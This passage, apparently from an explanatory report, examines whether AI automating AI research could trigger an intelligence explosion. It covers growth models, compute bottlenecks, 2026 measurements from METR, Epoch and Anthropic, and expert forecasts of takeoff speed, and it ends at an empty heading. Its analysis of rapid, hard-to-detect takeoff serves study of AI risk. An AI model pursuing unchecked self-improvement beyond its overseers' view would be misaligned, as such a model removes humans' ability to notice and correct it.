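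Progress could instead accelerate faster than Chan and colleagues estimate, because they start from today's doubling time and leave out the jump in pace that millions of AI researchers might bring. If the first doubling took one month, the same formula would give a further tenfold speed-up in about four months.

For a rival, the gap between the two projects may matter more than the leader's speed. At today's pace, six months of progress makes software about 2.5 times as efficient. If two companies follow the 17-month path six months apart, the leader's software will be about fifty times as efficient as its rival's when the leader reaches the tenfold mark. Ord's worry about a widening lead is therefore well founded if the model holds that long, though a fifty-fold gap in software efficiency would not necessarily mean a similar gap in weapons or money.

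Chan and colleagues' calculation doesn't cover how far an explosion would go before it stopped. Davidson and the economist Tom Houlden modeled this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model has three main inputs: the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, the value of *r*, and the distance between the first fully automated systems and the best software that could ever run on the same hardware. As software approaches that limit, *r* falls, and the explosion ends. They drew the inputs at random from ranges they thought plausible and ran the model many times.

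They estimated a chance of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Their "years of progress" count recent gains from both hardware and software, although all the gains in the model come from software. Three such years would therefore be more progress than three years of software gains alone.

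One critic commented on the post that half the inputs for one part of the estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and that he saw no justification for the assumed losses from running many researchers in parallel. He worried that the formal presentation would make readers think the model constrained the answer more than it did. This criticism is fair, though it applies more to the 60% figure than to the model's structure. A model with a built-in limit is still better than one that runs to infinity, and Davidson and Houlden's central case is much milder than the overnight takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008. Three years of progress in one year could still be very dangerous if the systems at the start of that year can already do all the work of an AI company.

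### Ord's theorem about generation time

All these models simplify by treating the loop as continuous, so that each improvement instantly makes the researchers more productive. In practice, somebody has to find the improvement, build it into a new system, and put the system to work, so progress comes in steps that may each last months. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. The howl seems to swell smoothly, but if the microphone and speaker are thirty metres apart, it rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them.

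Ord (August 2026) asks what happens to the infinity if the steps stay in the model. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the generation times, and let *A* be any measure of the AI's ability. He proves that *A* reaches infinity by some finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- *A* eventually exceeds every finite level as the generations go by.

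This follows from adding up the generation times. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the sum is finite, infinitely many generations fit in by the time that sum has elapsed, so if *A* grows without bound over the generations, it will have passed every finite level by then.

Improvement can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total. Shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee this. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a total that grows without limit, while generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. If the total time is finite, even small and diminishing improvements produce an infinity, provided that they add up without limit. Otherwise, no improvement per generation is large enough to do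 so.

Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published the same series in 1985, with terms that add up to 4 years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + ...).

If no generation can take less than three months, because a chip factory or a training run needs that long, the first four generations still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so an observer could not tell the two cases apart for the first 45 months. Every later generation also takes three months, so speed doubles four times a year, which is steady exponential growth at 16-fold a year. At the end of the fourth year, when Solomonoff's machines become infinitely fast, these machines are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their tenth doubling comes after five years and three months, whereas in Solomonoff's series it comes about a day and a half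 before the end of year four.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Some loops are short, since an AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that surrounds it, in seconds. But these cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects their improvements to run out if nothing else changes. Designing better initial training takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

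A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows growth faster than any exponential. If each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current level to that level, then starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, a gain of more than three million times in fifteen months. Ord also points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would already produce a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

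The speed of progress depends on how much each generation of AI systems can improve on the last. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. For progress to be ten times faster with a new generation every three months, each generation would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last. If each generation could at most double efficiency, progress would be no more than one and a half times as fast as today, however many AI researchers were at work.

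A three-month training run is a serious obstacle only if there is also a limit on how much one run can improve the next system. Suppose there is no such limit, and the growth rate in Chan and colleagues' model changes only once every three months, when a new generation starts work. The tenfold speed-up then arrives after about 18 months instead of 17.

Eth and Davidson expect companies to shorten their training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, they suggest, a company could train a system with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. It would have good reason to shorten its runs in a race where systems go out of date within weeks. They even imagine training time approaching zero. Ord doubts that it could get that far, and he seems right that there is a limit, since any physical process takes some minimum time. But a minimum of a week would allow very different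 politics from a minimum of three months, and the theorem doesn't establish which to expect.

Ord sketches a path he finds plausible, in which progress starts at the exponential pace that people set. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops climbing and progress continues at a much faster exponential pace. Finally, growth levels off as the technology approaches a ceiling.

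He also warns against identifying an explosion from a few months of data. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of a hyperbola, but growth that continued in this pattern would never reach infinity. An *r* above 1 today also doesn't guarantee anything about *r* later. He would like companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than *r*.

### What the letter *A* leaves out

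Most of these models track efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, so they describe an explosion in the amount of labour. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making its successors smarter and presumably would when that helped more. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Doubling the researchers' intelligence might help far more than doubling their number. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case estimates of *r* based on efficiency would be too high.

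Thorstad's chess example also depends on the choice of measure. The linear gains he cited are in chess ratings, which are logarithmic. Ord notes that the same record shows exponential improvement if we measure a program by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so the example is weaker evidence for either side than it looks.

There is also a technical reason to doubt, as Toner and colleagues do, that skill at AI research would carry over quickly to other fields. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits that method fairly well, because an AI can try out a change and see whether training improves. Biology rarely offers such quick checks. Chan and colleagues add that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current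 rate of progress, and that people may struggle to write useful examples for systems better than themselves. A software explosion could therefore make AI extraordinarily good at programming and AI research some time before it makes AI that good at virology or military command.

Tasks that resist automation are another obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and three economists in which automating hardware and software research fast enough can lead to an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks would resist automation.

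### Whether a million researchers need more chips

The most important objection to the software loop is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but the same data centres as before, the researchers might have to wait a very long time to run their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu replace research labour in Jones's equation with a function of two inputs, labour *L* and computing power for research *K*. The function's elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other.

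An example shows how much depends on σ. Start with one unit of each input, give them equal weight, and multiply the labour by a million while leaving the chips alone:

- If σ is 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. Clever researchers find ways to do without most of the experiments.
- If σ is 1, it rises a thousandfold.
- If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and no further increase in labour can push it past that.

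Below 1, the chips cap research effort. An explosion on fixed hardware is then impossible in the long run whatever the value of *r*, although progress could still surge before research effort reaches the cap.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite results from two specifications. In the baseline, which counts research computing as it stands, labour and computing substitute for each other easily, which would permit an explosion. The other specification assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that case labour and computing are complements, with σ below 1, and the explosion fails.

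Better software could ease a shortage of computing power, because each experiment would need less of it. Eth and Davidson imagine a time when anyone can train a system as good as GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, on a laptop. Such gains let researchers run more experiments if the kind they need stays fixed, but not if the experiments must be close to the size of the latest system. In that case, Chan and colleagues explain, better algorithms make the experiments and the main training run more efficient in the same proportion. The company uses its gains to train a more capable system, the experiments have to keep pace with it, and the company can run no more of them than before.

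The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But a small test would have underrated the transformer, and predicting how well a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new design will perform best at that scale. A million capable AI researchers might, however, find better ways to extrapolate from small experiments.

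Eth and Davidson also expect automated researchers to save computing by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping a run as soon as the result is clear, and concentrating on scaffolds and prompts, which need little computing. More speculatively, they suggest that the field could move to a kind of AI that people or machines design explicitly, without training. The first three measures seem nearly certain to help. But a company can eliminate its wasted experiments only once, and to sustain an explosion it would need to keep finding savings of a similar size.

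Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which σ is 1 and computing has two-thirds of the weight. A thousandfold increase in AI researchers then raises research effort only tenfold, and progress accelerates only if one-third of *r* exceeds 1. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, all low enough that progress would fizzle. This may be too pessimistic, because it ignores the possibility that experiments will need less computing as software improves. The 17-month figure doesn't include this correction, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside bottlenecks from computing and data.

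In practice, companies would keep buying chips as AI research accelerated. If chips do limit research, a million AI researchers would still make the most of each new data centre, but after the initial gains progress would follow the growth of computing power. That growth has been fast by most standards, but it depends on factories, power stations and construction crews, so it is harder to compress into a few months and harder to hide from a rival.

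To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing what they discover. They also propose testing how often improvements that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. Two of Chan's co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work at companies that have such figures, but the published calculation relies on counts of public papers. The most informative tests would need a training run at full frontier scale, so only a few companies could carry them out.

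## What measurements up to late 2026 show about acceleration

If AI already speeds up AI research, some acceleration might be visible well before full automation. Several organisations now publish figures that could show it.

An intelligence explosion requires doubling times that keep shrinking. Steady exponential growth, however fast, doesn't show one. Suppose one measure of AI doubles every six months, while another takes six months for its first doubling and three-quarters as long for each one after that. After a year, the first has grown fourfold and the second about 5.4-fold, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After eighteen months, the first has grown eightfold and the second nearly thirtyfold. A single drop in the doubling time, say from seven months to four, could be the start of the second pattern or a one-time shift to faster steady growth.

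Even if doubling times kept shrinking, that wouldn't prove AI was the cause, because companies keep adding chips and staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether progress would still speed up if the amount of human labour and training chips stopped growing. They call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration, and it is hard to see from outside. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a research system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

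The share of research that AI does also differs from the resulting speed-up. If writing code takes a quarter of a researcher's time, and AI writes 80% of the code ten times as fast as the researcher would, the researcher's work as a whole goes only about 1.2 times as fast, because four-fifths of it hasn't changed.

The rate of progress may rise even less, because research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up roughly a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same weight in research, and chips can partly substitute for it (σ = 1), making researchers four times as productive would raise total research effort by only about 60%.

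### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known series of measurements. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fitted a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Both horizons refer to the time people need, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

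| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. METR corrected its calculations that March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

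Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks. It found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Later estimates lie in between. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic reports a doubling "roughly every four months".

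The measured doubling time is shorter for periods that start later. An accelerating trend would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up around 2024, because a period that starts in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. Later estimates are about four months, compared with METR's 89 days, so they don't show the doubling time shrinking further, although they don't all measure quite the same thing. The horizon more than doubled in under three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which looks faster, but this is only one pair of models, with horizons near the length at which METR's test stops working well.

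To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few long ones, and a lucky success or two can move it by many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes a passage saying it was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. So the series gives no firm estimate for the spring and summer of 2026, when Anthropic reports a very large increase in automation.

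A longer series of time-horizon measurements would still need careful interpretation, because horizons could start doubling faster even if the underlying research did not speed up. This could happen if a system that can manage a two-week project needs few new skills to manage a four-week one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

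The scale is roughly logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time the computing power used in training grows 2.7-fold, so a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to about a tenfold yearly increase in computing power, or better algorithms with the same effect. A constant number of points per year therefore means steady exponential growth in those terms. In an explosion, each year's gain in points would be larger than the last.

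Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace has stayed roughly steady since the speedup.

AI doing AI research probably did not cause the 2024 change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that as late as February 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero. A more likely cause is that companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1.

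Epoch's fitted trends are a better guide to whether the index is still accelerating than comparisons between a few chosen models, which can make it look as if it is. From GPT-4 to o1 the best score rose about 9 points a year, from o1 to GPT-5 about 12, and from GPT-5 to Astra about 16. But GPT-5 was slightly below the trend when it came out, so growth looks slower before it and faster after it.

### What the companies measure about themselves

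Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation. It rates its research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

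*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic got these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Because Anthropic used its own AI to grade its AI, a consistent bias in the grader's judgement would affect the whole index.

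The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably largely real, but it may exaggerate how sudden the change was. If many kinds of work were just short of AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement could have brought them all to AL4 within a few months. The index also can't exceed 100%, so it can't by itself show whether progress will keep accelerating.

Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people then had trouble reviewing it all, and review became the new constraint. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

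Companies have often estimated the speed-up from AI by asking their employees. Anthropic's researchers put their gain from using Mythos Preview at about fourfold. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such answers are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had helped. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

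In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of progress due to AI. This finding is in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the company's tests of the model.

An outside study in November found something close to that threshold. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to information on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, which draws on the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, by the company's own index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports that METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up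 to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

The two findings are compatible. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, slightly less than double. At the top of METR's interval, AI would have more than doubled the pace.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress, not just taking over part of the work. METR acknowledges that it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic could redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years before. METR also says its estimate could prove too low, because automating more of the research may speed up development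 further.

METR compared two periods, so we can't tell from its result whether the pace is still rising. Anthropic could have moved to a steady pace nearly twice the old one, or it could still be accelerating. Most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous work might soon matter more.

Anthropic could nearly double its pace while Epoch's index rose steadily because Epoch follows the best model from any company, so a company that is catching up can accelerate without changing the overall trend much. The two indexes also use different tests. If AI were speeding up research at every leading company, the industry's best models should eventually improve faster too. The pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026 make it harder to judge whether that should have happened already.

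### OpenAI's intern and the tests of open-ended research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set this definition and judged whether its system met it. Help Net Security reported that even among successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in.

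Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests the company finds such AI valuable. But the figure measures an input to research rather than the results, and the share may have been tiny at the start.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If each new model were a much better researcher than the last, we would expect those scores to climb, so this is evidence against a feedback loop that is already compounding. It isn't strong evidence about next year, because a system can improve at most parts of a task and still fail the whole until it learns the one remaining part, when its score may jump.

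An independent test suggests what that part might be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

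Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge too harshly when someone else answers their own question. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the result fits Naam's reading and Amdahl's law, with judging which findings are worth having as the bottleneck. It also shows why a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of how soon a company could do without its researchers.

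### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the loop is now. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The first is the *r* of the earlier models. They take it to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The third is the 6.5 ECI points that come with each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The second therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must raise total research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

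To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, since employees probably overestimate their gains. If human labour is only a third of research effort, the figure falls to about 3%.

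However, the 15% threshold is uncertain. By one estimate the paper lists, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times, when all methods are counted. At that rate, *r* is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a return of 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since OpenAI and others began running so many coding agents, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold.

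An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points added nothing to researchers' productivity and the last eight quadrupled it, the current return would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has probably been rising. Their calculation makes it unlikely that the loop has been sustaining itself since early 2025, but it is only weak evidence about the next generation of models. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as a loose first draft and says that it cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

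The loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is only good at improving one of them. Perfecting that process halves the total computing power needed. The other process then accounts for nearly all of what remains, and progress slows again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. An outside observer would see doubling times shrink for a while, just as they would at the start of an explosion.

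They think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, than in broad abilities in the near term. The benchmarks and METR's tasks disproportionately test these narrow skills, so these measures might rise steeply even if AI became only slightly more useful to an army or a weapons laboratory.

### Indicators that would separate the rival views

People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both explain most of the current data. Toner and colleagues found at their workshop that what one participant saw as a bottleneck, another could see as a source of future growth. For example, Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce found that the company's AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A sceptic can say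 that human attention limits how much AI speeds up research, while an optimist can say that the agents could do up to five times as much if people supervised them less closely. Which of them is right depends on how good the agents' work would be without supervision, which the waiting time doesn't measure.

Toner and colleagues therefore suggest watching several kinds of evidence together. They arrange research skills as a ladder:

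1. software and hardware engineering
2. conducting experiments
3. proposing ideas
4. setting the direction of a whole research programme

How quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next may help predict when it will reach the top. Many benchmarks cover the first rung and a few cover the second, but the January 2026 report identified none for the upper two. An intelligence explosion would require the skills on those two rungs, and if AI plateaued, people would still have to supply them. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is a small step towards testing those skills.

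They also want better measures of how well AI handles "messy" tasks, which have vague goals and depend on other people, and of whether it can learn new skills while it works. Steady improvement in both would be strong evidence against the view that AI is automating only the easy part of research.

Anthropic's study offers some support for the idea that people inside companies keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. The share of AI sessions in which employees mainly set up, directed or supervised AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week.

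Hiring is another of their indicators, because a company that expects to automate junior engineers' work soon has little reason to recruit them. The share of beginners among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. But its technical teams kept growing, and the company was changing so quickly in other ways that the study can't show AI was the only cause. Toner and colleagues also warn that employment may be slow to reflect automation, since AI could sideline employees before a company changes its hiring plans.

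The most useful numbers would be direct inputs to models of acceleration. Like Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending. They also want to know how fast algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces. Toner and colleagues would add the gap between the AI systems a company uses internally and those it has released, which would help outsiders judge how much they are missing.

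Publishing measurements regularly would matter because a real explosion would leave little time to notice it. On Chan and colleagues' 17-month path to a tenfold speed-up, the pace of progress doubles in about nine and a half months and reaches tenfold less than eight months later. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and about a year of earlier data, to detect a near-doubling.

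## What surveys and forecasting platforms say about takeoff speed

Measurements suggest that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but they can't tell us how long the rest would take or how it would end. People turn to forecasts for that, and tend to run three questions together:

- When will AI match human experts?
- Once it does, how long will takeoff last?
- How likely is a catastrophe within a stated time afterwards?

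Most published forecasts give only a date for the arrival of human-level AI. People who expect it in 2030 may disagree about whether takeoff will last six months or twenty years, and someone who expects a six-month takeoff may still think it will go well.

### Dates of arrival

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It published the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

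AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance by 2061. The date was 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date in the latest round was 2098. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the 56-year gap is so large, but machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. If wording can shift the answers by half a century, they are little help in deciding whether takeoff would last six months or six years.

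The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

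The institute's very demanding definition of AGI makes those late dates less reassuring. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do all the work of an AI company but was only an average barrister or novelist wouldn't count. An intelligence explosion could therefore start, and perhaps finish, well before the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

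Asking experts to predict what the panel will later agree on has led the institute to misstate a forecast before. It once reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but changed the wording after a critic objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. An expert could predict that and still be nearly certain that the rapid scenario wouldn't happen, just as someone can predict that a candidate will get 23% of the vote and be nearly certain that the candidate will lose.

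In *Automating AI Research*, an essay from May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will exist that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", though he doesn't expect one in 2026. Such a system would come near the start of an intelligence explosion. His main reason for the forecast is that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, in which people make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is already good at much of this. On one test of whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

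Clark also reports evidence against his view. Small models that AI agents trained further scored 25% to 28%, while versions that human researchers trained scored 51%. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, though he argues that it may not need to. Clark works for a company that would profit from this kind of automation, but he calls his conclusion reluctant and argues almost entirely from public data. He doesn't forecast how long the successor would take to build or how much better it would be.

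More recent forecasts give even earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows its development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and on the first general AI system. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for general AI, with about 1,900. The later date is for a system that can, among other things, control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. It isn't for superintelligence, so the gap of about four years between the dates isn't a forecast of how long a takeoff would last.

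Subtracting one median date from the other would be unreliable even if the later question were about superintelligence. Suppose we think three futures are equally likely. General AI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2035 in the first, 2030 and 2031 in the second, and 2040 and 2041 in the third. The median dates are 2030 and 2035, five years apart, but takeoff lasts only one year in two of the three futures. To learn how long people expect takeoff to last, someone has to ask them directly.

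### How long takeoff would last

AI Impacts asked about takeoff speed directly in its 2022 survey. It told some respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that global technological progress would become dramatically faster as a result, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. When asked about machines vastly better than humans at all professions, which is close to superintelligence, respondents gave medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

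An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom produced similar answers. Their 170 respondents gave a median 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

So the typical respondent considered a takeoff of under two years unlikely but plausible. The surveys can't show much more than that, because a takeoff of three years and one of twenty-five both fall between the two points. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the forecast arrival dates in the AI Impacts survey moved twelve years closer between the 2022 round and the next.

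AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also asked about the feedback loop itself, using a question AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, AI will improve faster and speed up technology in general, and that this could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". Of the 299 researchers who answered in 2023, a little over half chose "about even chance" or higher.

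The argument is only that the loop could have this effect, so a researcher who saw a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold speed-up might reasonably call it broadly correct. The result therefore doesn't show that half the field expects an intelligence explosion, though some writers cite it that way. The argument also starts from AI that already does nearly all research, and it concerns technology as a whole, not just AI software.

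Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, researchers expected human-level AI sooner than in the previous round, and their typical estimate of the danger rose. Neither change implies that they now expect a faster takeoff. They might, for instance, think that the first human-level systems will arrive earlier but be so expensive to run that takeoff will be slower.

Metaculus has asked how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, which it describes as able to do any task at least as well as the best humans. The question is useful, but its starting point is quite low. Metaculus counts a system as weakly general if it passes a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A system could pass them and still be unable to do AI research, so part of the interval might pass before AI starts to speed up its own development.

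### What 25 researchers said about the loop

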